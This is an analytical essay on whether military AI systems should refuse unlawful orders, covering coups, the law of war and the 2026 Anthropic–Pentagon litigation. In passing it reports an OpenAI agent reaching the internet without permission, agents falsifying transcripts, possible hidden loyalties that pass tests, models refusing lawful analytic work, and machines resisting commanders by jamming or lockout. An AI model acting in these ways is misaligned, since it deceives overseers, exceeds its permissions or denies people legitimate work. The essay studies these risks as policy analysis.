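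People disagree about when review should happen. Filler thinks that as machines become too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility moves to those who design the system, write its rules of engagement and authorise its use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues instead that decisions made beforehand can't replace control during a specific attack, and suggests that armies may need to run such systems at human speed. The ICRC asks commanders to assess in advance whether every strike a weapon might make would be lawful, and considers this possible only if they tightly restrict the weapon's targets, area and time of operation.

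Filler's approach might work for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, because the targets are almost always lawful. It works badly for an order to clear a neighbourhood, because who is in the street at the time determines whether a strike is lawful.

Reviewing each attack as it happens has problems of its own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand targets a day is rubber-stamping them. Over a 12-hour shift, that person would have about 43 seconds for each target. ARI points out that autonomy is most useful when no human can step in, such as when communications are lost.

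OpenAI's experience is discouraging for human oversight. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. An army would presumably watch its weapons more closely than a company watches its test machines, but an enemy would also be trying to confuse it.

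OpenAI now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Supporters of compliant AI forces can accept automatic monitors that pause an action and call a person. But a monitor that pauses an attack because it looks illegal is a limited form of machine refusal. Its designers still have to decide what happens if the person it calls is the one who ordered the attack.

### Prosecution and courts

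Prosecution comes too late for the victims, so it protects people mainly by deterring commanders. An AI force could strengthen that deterrence, because a commander who gives an order directly to machines has fewer subordinates to blame. Filler also notes that an AI system can keep detailed records of the information it used and the options it rejected, which would give a prosecutor better evidence than soldiers' memories.

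But those records have to be trustworthy. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Someone outside the chain of command also has to see the records. Hugh Thompson reported the killing at My Lai the same day, and even then the brigade commander barely investigated. If the only witnesses are machines that report to the commander, he may be able to prevent an investigation.

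The people in the middle may also be hard to convict. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that military personnel who use autonomous systems keep their duty to disobey unlawful orders. But Australian military law, his example, excuses someone who obeyed an unlawful order if he didn't know it was unlawful and could not reasonably be expected to have known. An operator who sees only a machine's summary of a target could often use that defence. Walker-Munro's remedy is to ensure that operators can check the system's information, if necessary against other surveillance, before anyone gives the order. This is sensible, but it sacrifices some of the speed for which armies want these systems.

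Deterrence also fails if commanders expect their own government to protect them. The Justice Department's opinion on the boat strikes reportedly offered such protection to the troops who took part. A commander of an AI force could seek a similar opinion and would have far fewer people to reassure before acting on it.

Courts can act in time against some unlawful orders. If a president illegally sends machines to patrol a city, a judge may be able to order them out within days, and the harm from their compliance is mostly reversible. But review of an attack can come too late. Eight months after the first boat strike, the Pentagon's inspector general was still only planning an evaluation. If machines obey an order to kill prisoners, a court can only decide afterwards whom to punish.

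## The case for AI forces that refuse unlawful orders

Unlike a court, a subordinate can prevent the killing of prisoners by refusing the order. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) argues that the possibility of refusal protects a country from its own chain of command, and that automation could remove this protection. Torges writes for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

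In an army, each level breaks the orders it receives into smaller ones. A few levels down, "Take and hold this island" becomes an instruction to steer one ship to a set of coordinates. The army holds together because each level normally obeys the one above. But subordinates keep a narrow freedom to question an order, or to refuse it if it is manifestly unlawful. Because of this freedom, which Torges calls a safety valve, a commander's corruption doesn't automatically spread to everyone below him.

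Perfectly loyal machines would not be free to refuse orders. Under the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous ones, which replace human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused. A lead drone could take over the crewed aircraft's role, and another system could direct the lead drones. Torges sees no reason in principle why this could not continue until a single person commands a fully automated force. Whoever controlled that position would control everything below it. That could be a hacker, a commander staging a coup, or an AI system in the chain with its own aims.

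The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force. Suppose that a plotter needs at least half of it, and that each commander he approaches has a 10% chance of joining him, independently of the others. With 1,000 commanders of equal strength, he can expect about 100 recruits and has practically no chance of getting 500. With three commanders he needs two, and his chance is

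$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

In an example with invented numbers, a plot with one commander has a 10% chance of success. If there is also a 90% chance that the commander's machines refuse the illegal order, the plot's chance of success falls to 1%.

Refusal is most useful against a commander who has genuine authority and misuses it. Codes that authenticate orders don't help there, because the orders are authentic. Refusal does much less against a hacker who has taken over the model itself, since he can presumably switch off its refusals. A system with aims of its own may also ignore its rules for refusing.

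Armies could avoid the problem by keeping people in the chain of command. Torges doubts that they will, because automation could give them more capability at lower cost, and an army whose rival has automated may feel forced to automate too. If he is right, the practical choice is whether to build machines that can refuse unlawful orders.

### Coups and crowds

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that constitutional protections depend on people in the armed forces being willing to disobey illegal orders. A constitution can forbid a president to arrest legislators, but the ban does little good if everyone he sends is willing to make the arrests.

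In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

Forethought concludes that aligning AI systems with the people they serve is not enough, because a perfectly aligned system that loyally served someone staging a coup would be catastrophic. Such a system would be working throughout, in Feaver's sense. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists this kind of loyalty as the first of three new dangers from advanced AI. Leaders who replaced their personnel with systems loyal only to them would no longer need anyone's cooperation to seize power, even in an established democracy.

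Human Rights Watch raised the same fear about crowds in *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report against autonomous weapons. A ruler who sends soldiers against his own people has to worry that the soldiers will turn on him, as the Petrograd garrison turned on the tsar, but he wouldn't have that worry with robots.

Human Rights Watch, however, wants governments to ban or regulate autonomous weapons by treaty, rather than build robots that refuse. One of its reasons, given in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), is that such weapons would struggle at protests because they can't understand subtle clues to what people intend. If so, they couldn't reliably refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, because they couldn't tell it from a violent one. Geofencing, one of Forethought's suggestions, is a cruder rule that might work better. It would restrict where weapons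 can operate, so that they wouldn't have to judge a crowd at all.

These arguments can make human soldiers sound more dependable than they are. In the 2025 survey of American troops, at most about half said they would disobey even a flagrantly criminal order, so obedient machines would replace a fairly weak check. But a plotter doesn't know which officers will refuse, and each one he approaches may report him, problems he wouldn't have with an obedient AI force.

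### The duty to take precautions

Lawyers might be able to derive a machine's refusal from existing rules in the law of war. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) attempts this, starting from Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics to minimise harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards these duties as customary law that binds every state.

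Grimal and Pollard argue that AI systems will sometimes be able to check a target better than people can. In their view, a commander who has such a system available but uses something else that harms more civilians breaches his duty, though he may save a scarce weapon for a place where he will need it more. They also argue that a system able to make an extra check on a target must be able to refuse, as when a missile detects a hospital beside its target and withdraws or destroys itself.

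The last step needs more support than they give it. Article 57 puts its duties on people, and the previous section's compliant machine, which warns the commander and asks him to confirm, would help him meet those duties. The step is strongest when the missile can't contact the commander, because Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and by then perhaps only the missile can do so.

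The argument for a better check is weakest against a commander who knows that he is shelling a hospital and doesn't care, since he learns nothing new from the check. Grimal and Pollard need a different rule for him, the customary duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, which they think should apply to machines as it does to soldiers. They add that a machine could follow the rule without fearing a court-martial or being called a coward.

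They propose to put each order through a series of checks:

1. Is the order authentic?
2. Is the target military, is the expected harm to civilians proportionate, and has the commander taken all feasible precautions?
3. Does the order comply with the customs of war, the relevant treaties and the country's own military manuals?

If the order fails, the system can respond in three ways. In "passive refusal" it reports the problem and lets the commander give a similar order again. In "active refusal" it rejects the order but will still consider similar ones, and in "preventative refusal" it also blocks similar orders in future. Passive refusal is barely refusal, and most supporters of compliant machines could accept it. Preventative refusal comes close to resistance, because it stops the commander from trying again.

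Some of the benefit would come from catching honest mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. Grimal and Pollard think their checks might have picked up the airliner's identification signal. But a system that overrides people because its sensors are wrong can be worse than having no system. Grimal and Pollard compare theirs to the anti-stall mechanism that corrects a pilot's error, and they acknowledge that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max.

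### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue more generally that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agents would be loyal to their principals within those limits but refuse to act illegally even if their principals demanded it. Maurer's comparison of a general to a company's lawyer describes a similar role.

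Criminal law is written for people, so a drone that kills a prisoner doesn't commit murder. O'Keefe and his colleagues therefore suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents directly, without making them legal persons with rights. A designer could also ask whether an act would be a crime if a soldier did it.

Forethought supports the idea but leaves open which laws an agent should have to follow, how it should decide whether an action is likely to break them, and in what contexts this should be compulsory. The list of laws has to be short, because an ammunition convoy that obeyed every traffic regulation during an invasion would be useless. Forethought's minimal alternative is a rule that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, though it concedes that this would be hard to assess.

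Davidson and colleagues want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and to oversee the projects that develop it. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. To see what this buys, suppose that any one model has a 10% chance of obeying an illegal order it should refuse. If one model runs the whole force, there is a 10% chance that the whole force obeys. If three independent models run a third each, the chance that the whole force obeys falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third of it obeys rises to

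$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

This is a good trade only if a third of the force can't take the capital. Companies that train on similar data may also produce models that fail on the same orders, which would leave little to gain or lose from the trade.

### Why unwise orders are different

An AI force can refuse unlawful orders without judging whether orders are wise. Such a force would have left Afghanistan on President Biden's schedule, whatever it predicted about the Afghan army. It would follow Feaver and Kohn's rule, which allows disobedience only when an order is illegal. Cohn and colleagues observe that all sides in the debate over military disobedience largely agree that officers must resist manifestly illegal orders.

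There is good reason for machines to be stricter than people about obeying lawful orders. In *When Not to Obey Orders*, Milburn (2019) describes several lawful orders that he disobeyed. As a lieutenant in Mogadishu, he had his platoon hand out food despite orders to give the local people nothing. As a battalion commander in Iraq, he let his companies give fuel to their police partners, although a standing order forbade this in the hope of forcing the Iraqi supply system to start working. He may have been right both times, but he was one officer. If every machine in the force had handled fuel as he did, the policy would have ended without anyone in authority deciding to end it.

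Grimal and Pollard also want the system to reject orders that comply with the law of war if "human error is in evidence", and they count revenge and self-preservation among the human flaws it should look for. But the right to be wrong covers a frightened president's lawful orders too. Supporters of refusal can drop this part of the scheme and keep the rest. That could reasonably include the check against rules of engagement, since a machine that refuses a captain's order because it breaks the president's rules is enforcing civilian control.

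An AI force that accepts the civilian right to be wrong, and so refuses only clearly illegal orders, will carry out disputed ones, such as a contested deployment under the Insurrection Act. It won't resign, and it won't complain to Congress unless someone designs it to do so. A leader who wants to entrench himself and keeps his orders arguably lawful would therefore meet less resistance from such a force than from human officers.

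### Petrov's alarm

People often cite Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to disbelieve the Soviet early-warning system as proof that human judgement saves lives. Golby objected in his review for The Strategy Bridge that praise for this decision depends on hindsight.

One way to test the objection is to work out what Petrov could have known at the time. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 of an American attack that night, that the system would detect a real attack 95% of the time, and that it gave a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights. The chance that the alarm was real was then

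$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

But Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just the five missiles the system had reported. If only one real attack in 20 would look that small, and most false alarms would, the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.5%. These inputs are guesses, but they make his disbelief look reasonable even to someone who doesn't know how the night ended. He also had reason to distrust the system, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as new and untested.

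Whether Petrov should have decided alone remains unsettled. A government might want to hear about even a 0.5% chance of nuclear attack. But if reporting the alarm as real carried even a 5% risk of a mistaken launch, the report was about ten times as likely to cause one as to warn of a real attack. Accounts also differ on what he did. According to the Center, he didn't report the alert up the chain of command, but Petrov later said that he had telephoned his superiors to report a malfunction. If he did, Golby's charge of arrogance is much weaker.

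Petrov is a poor example of why AI forces should refuse unlawful orders, because nobody had given him one. A law-following machine at his desk would have found nothing illegal in passing on the alarm and probably would have done so. His story instead supports doubting one's information before an irreversible act. Grimal and Pollard's checks on the target come closer to this than any rule about illegality.

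Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* questions whether one person deciding in the moment reflects the right priorities better than a well-designed system. It argues that people exercise control mainly when they design the system, and that human oversight can't reliably make up for a bad design. Petrov did make up for one, but another officer on the same shift might have followed the procedure. Designers could build his reasons into a machine, for instance by programming it to treat a small attack as doubtful if only one kind of sensor reports it. But they would have to think of those reasons beforehand, and the designers of the Soviet system hadn't foreseen that sunlight reflected from clouds could look like missiles.

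### Changing the law or the machine

A ruler who wants obedient machines can get them without persuasion, by changing the law they follow, replacing the people who interpret it, or retraining the machines.

In July 1934 Hitler's government passed a one-sentence law declaring the political murders of the preceding days lawful acts of self-defence by the state. A ruler who can legalise killings afterwards can also legalise them beforehand, and a machine that followed only national statutes would then have no basis for refusing to carry them out.

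Grimal and Pollard consider a milder case, in which the American government under President George W. Bush defined torture so narrowly that it could claim its harsh interrogations were legal. They argue that military doctrine may interpret a treaty but can't weaken it, so a machine should keep refusing to torture even if a new manual allows it. This would work if someone built the machine to put the treaty above its government's interpretation of it, but few governments would buy such a machine. Grimal and Pollard concede that each country would adopt whichever version of their test suited its existing practice. National safeguards can be weak too. Forethought points out that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time.

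A government can replace the officials who interpret the law more easily than it can pass a new one. A machine that accepts the attorney general's opinion as final will carry out anything the attorney general approves, while one that relies entirely on its own reading will decide legal questions that nobody appointed it to decide. The sensible compromise is for the machine to accept the government's opinion on disputed orders but not on manifestly unlawful ones. In the boat campaign, such a machine would probably have carried out the first strike, which the Justice Department had approved. It should have refused to kill the survivors, provided that it recognised them as shipwrecked and didn't accept a claim that the wreck was the target.

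Retraining is the most serious of the three threats. The Chinese leadership needed about two weeks to prepare its troops for Tiananmen Square, whereas a software update could change every machine in an army overnight, leaving no soldier who remembered the old rules. The ruler might not need to remove the refusals openly. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A model with such a loyalty might refuse illegal orders in every public test but obey them when they came from one person.

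This objection shows that refusal isn't sufficient protection, but refusal is still useful. All three routes take preparation and need the help of legislators, lawyers or engineers, any of whom might object or reveal the plan. A president who decides on a coup and wants troops in parliament that night has no time for these routes, and a rogue general who controls neither the law nor the training can't use them. If the force obeyed every order, neither the president nor the general would need to prepare the machines.

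Someone still has to build refusal into the machines. Torges observes that commanders often resist checks on their own orders, and that such checks typically can't be introduced unless commanders agree. A legislature would therefore probably do best to require machine refusal early, before any leader has a particular order in mind.

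## Who decides what a military AI may refuse

A soldier who refuses an order usually decides to do so on the spot, whereas a machine's refusals depend on choices people made months earlier, while training it. The executive, the legislature, the courts and the developer all have some claim to make those choices. In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic went to court over a closely related question, whether the company could sell its Claude models to the military while forbidding two uses of them.

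### The memo and the ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

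According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

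Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

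Amodei refused on Anthropic's behalf in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal paperwork followed on 3 March.

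OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was describing a rival's contract just after losing his own, so the remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms. But the deal does show that another leading developer was willing to sell to the Pentagon.

### Two courts, two statutes

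Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within weeks and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had misused the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

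The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second statute. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it was wary of "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile.

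The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating against speech, while the appeals court thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Both decisions stand because the courts ruled on different designations. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the judges turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s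 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. In late November, the litigation was still open and the two sides had announced no settlement.

### Why the government objects to a supplier's limits

The government's case is the accountability argument for civilian control, applied to a company instead of a general. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

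The government can reasonably make this argument even if it doesn't want the forbidden uses. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But if the government accepts one supplier's list of limits, it will find it hard to reject the next, and a commander whose systems came from ten suppliers might have to consult ten lists before an operation.

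Some limits would also need interpreting during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him to call the company in real time if he needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote that it had never objected to a particular operation. But somebody has to grant any exceptions to a limit, and if that person works for the supplier, a private executive could decide whether a lawful attack goes ahead.

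Michael has since made the complaint broader. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If so, a weapons maker could hardly use Claude at all. But in Lin's account, Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two exclusions.

How much a supplier's refusal matters depends on whether the military can buy elsewhere. Suppose that each capable supplier has a 30% chance of excluding some lawful task, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 30% chance that the military can't get the task done. With four, the chance is

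$$0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$$

Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers therefore weakens his claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto. But the suppliers may not be independent. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked their company for similar limits on military use of its models. If all four suppliers adopted the same list, the chance would return to 30%, and the government's complaint would be much stronger.

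### Why a supplier may decline

Amodei claimed that a company may decline to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe. An engine maker can likewise refuse to certify a cargo engine for a fighter, even though flying a fighter is lawful. Anthropic did not claim a right to overrule the president. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, that it could choose another contractor, and that Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting operations.

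His reasons for the two exclusions differ. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle, but he considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them. His objection is a factual claim about the product, like an engineer's warning that a bridge won't carry tanks. The president may decide to take the risk, but the supplier doesn't have to provide the models for it.

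The exclusion of mass surveillance depends on the claim that some surveillance may be lawful only because Congress hasn't yet considered it. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to piece millions of them together. Amodei argued that AI can now assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

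This second reason would not excuse an officer. If he refused a lawful order because he thought the law was out of date, Feaver would say he had taken a decision that belonged to civilians. But the right to be wrong is a right against the government's own agents, and a company becomes an agent only by agreeing to supply something. Before that it can't shirk, because nobody has delegated anything to it.

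The government replies that in an emergency a company may not be free to decline. Congress passed the Defense Production Act because it thought the country might sometimes need goods their makers would rather not supply. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential, and Lin drew a similar inference. But the threats may not contradict each other, because a product can be both essential and risky if its maker might withhold it, and the risk grows as the military depends on it more. That could justify buying from another company, but it doesn't explain why a firm that sells boots to the Army should stop using Claude for its payroll.

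### A contract term and a refusing machine

The dispute was mostly about a contract, though both sides sometimes wrote as if Claude itself would refuse. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Once the Pentagon had Claude Gov on its systems, Anthropic could not see users' requests, alter the model or switch it off. A commander who used it for mass surveillance would have broken the contract, but the contract would not have stopped the model from doing the work.

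The appeals court relied on Anthropic's training of Claude when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform authorised tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

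Those refusals were not very principled. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Lin discusses a 2025 case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial model it was using refused some prompts. In cases like these, a model probably turns down lawful work because it resembles something harmful. An intelligence analyst has to read about violence, and a model that won't help with that is defective from the government's point of view, whatever its developer intended.

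The civilian right to be wrong applies differently to contract terms and to refusals built into a model. Civilians can read a contract term before they buy and walk away if they dislike it, so they keep their authority. The supplier is like an officer who turns down a post. A built-in refusal takes effect later, when the military may already be relying on the model. If the supplier disclosed the refusal and the government accepted it, the model is following a rule its principal approved, which Feaver would call working. If the supplier hid it, the model is more like an officer who agrees to an order and then stalls.

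Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson drew a similar line in her dissent, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority thought the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Feaver also defines shirking without regard to motive. Whichever reading of the statute is correct, Henderson's distinction is more useful for policy, because a government can plan around a limit it knows about.

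The phrase "any lawful use" also allows more refusals than the quarrel suggests. A model that refused to fire on shipwrecked sailors would not breach it, because killing them is unlawful. But if Executive Order 14215 leaves the president and the attorney general to decide what is lawful, "any lawful use" means any use the government's own lawyers approve, and a supplier that builds in a refusal they dispute risks losing the contract.

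### What developers tell their models

Developers have already written rules about refusing illegitimate orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process of gaining power is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts, elections and other checks, and whether the people seeking it act openly.

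OpenAI's Model Spec leaves less to the model's judgment. The December 2025 version ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them. OpenAI commits to never letting its models facilitate severe harms such as war crimes, persecution and mass surveillance, but it also tells them not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. A model that followed these rules would refuse to help with such harms but would not otherwise resist them.

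Anthropic's test would catch more abuses, including lawful steps towards dismantling a democracy. But that also makes it hard to reconcile with civilian control. A model applying it may refuse legal orders it judges illegitimate, as the officers who worry about constitutional corrosion might like to do, and the principles it applies come from a company. OpenAI's list also comes from a company, but it makes a model's refusals easier for a government to predict.

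Military models are the ones whose refusals matter most to the public, but people can't learn from either document what these models will do. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Lin's order confirms only that Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's protections. Claude Gov's monitoring system, for example, records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. OpenAI's commitments are general, and the Model Spec doesn't show how the company trains a model for classified work.

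### Rules set by statute

The executive shouldn't write the rules of refusal alone, because its orders are the ones that most need a check. Courts can interpret rules but are badly placed to draft them. The appeals court took more than six months to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude one supplier, and neither court had to consider which orders a model should refuse. Developers understand their models best but are unelected. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei acknowledged that a private company can't keep deciding these questions in the long run and said Congress must set the limits.

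That leaves the legislature. Its members answer to voters, so the government's own argument also supports letting it decide. Congress is one of the military's two civilian principals, so a machine that refuses a president's order because a statute forbids it is obeying civilians, and no company has substituted its judgement for theirs.

A statute could first list a few orders that every military model must refuse, such as orders to kill prisoners or to arrest legislators to stop a vote. For everything else, it could require suppliers to disclose the kinds of request they have trained a model to decline, and forbid hidden refusals. The Pentagon could then reject a model before relying on it. The law could make secret retraining harder by requiring the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees before it removes a required refusal, much as Maurer's safe harbour would have an officer report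 to them. Suppliers would keep the right to decline a sale, except where a law such as the Defense Production Act removes it.

A general law would also fit the problem better than designating one company. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon fears hidden refusals, it has as much reason to fear them from OpenAI or Google. And if the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, commanders will need some rules that stay the same from one model to the next.

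Congress could also settle the two original exclusions. It might require a warrant before the government analyses purchased location data in bulk, or set a standard of reliability that an autonomous weapon has to meet. Or it might permit both uses. Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer say that Congress had not considered the question.

Congress is slow, as Amodei himself has pointed out, and models change much faster than statutes. But the list of orders that a machine must refuse shouldn't need to change with each model. The ban on killing prisoners, for example, predates computers. Technical standards for testing do need frequent revision, and Congress could delegate those to an agency.

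A more serious objection is that a president can veto the bill. Unless two-thirds of both houses are willing to override him, Congress can enact such a law only while a president is willing to sign it. His party may also control Congress when he most needs checking. A legislature might write bad rules, requiring too many refusals or too few, but that objection is easier to answer, because the right to be wrong presumably covers legislators too, and voters can replace them.

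## How a machine's refusal could work and how often it would err

Even if Congress listed the orders that every military AI must refuse, engineers would still have to decide what a machine does when an order looks like one on the list, and how likely the match must be before the machine acts on it. These choices depend on each other, because a much higher error rate is tolerable in a machine that only asks for confirmation than in one that stops an attack.

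### Four ways to object

The mildest objection is to warn and proceed. The machine warns the commander that his target looks like a hospital, then fires unless he cancels the order. This takes a few seconds and may prevent an honest mistake, but people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Its operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. One restarted the machine several times during a real malfunction and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. In all, the machine overdosed six patients, three of whom died. Petrov had only one alarm to think about, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, but an officer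 using a modern system might face dozens at once.

A machine can also obey an order but report its objection to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general. This is the machine version of Shulkitas's deliberative friction, and in some ways it works better for machines than for officers. A commander can't retaliate by ruining a drone's career, and an inspector could easily search the reports of a thousand drones for a pattern. But because the order still goes ahead, recording an objection suits disputed orders whose effects a court can reverse and does not protect prisoners who are about to be killed.

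The third possibility is to pause until a second authorised person confirms the order. That person has to be independent of the first, since a commander's own deputy will probably confirm whatever the commander wants. Even an independent officer may have too little time or information to judge. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

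Pausing also fails when nobody answers, as in the communications blackouts that ARI describes, so designers must choose what the machine does if it gets no reply. If it stops, an enemy can halt an attack by jamming the radio, but if it proceeds, a criminal commander can get his way by switching the radio off. The sensible default depends on the task. A ship's defences should probably fire on an incoming missile, while a drone over a town should probably hold its fire.

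Finally, the machine can decline the order, explain why, and leave the commander free to give the job to someone else. Like a human officer, it should do this openly and early enough for him to find a replacement.

For now, most machine objections would be warnings to a headquarters. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes Agent Network, a system the Pentagon launched in June 2026, which turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds but leaves people to select the targets. Such a system could mark an option as probably unlawful. It could also silently leave the option out, which would be worse. Feaver and Kohn's rule that officers must present even the options they dislike should apply to software too.

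### Why most proposals stop short of resistance

A machine could go beyond refusing an order and resist, by jamming other drones or locking the commander out of his network. Few people who want machines to refuse unlawful orders also want them to resist.

A machine that wrongly resists an order does more harm than one that wrongly declines it. If it wrongly declines, the commander loses some time and sends another unit. If it wrongly resists, nobody can carry out the order, and a lawful decision by an elected government fails because of a software error.

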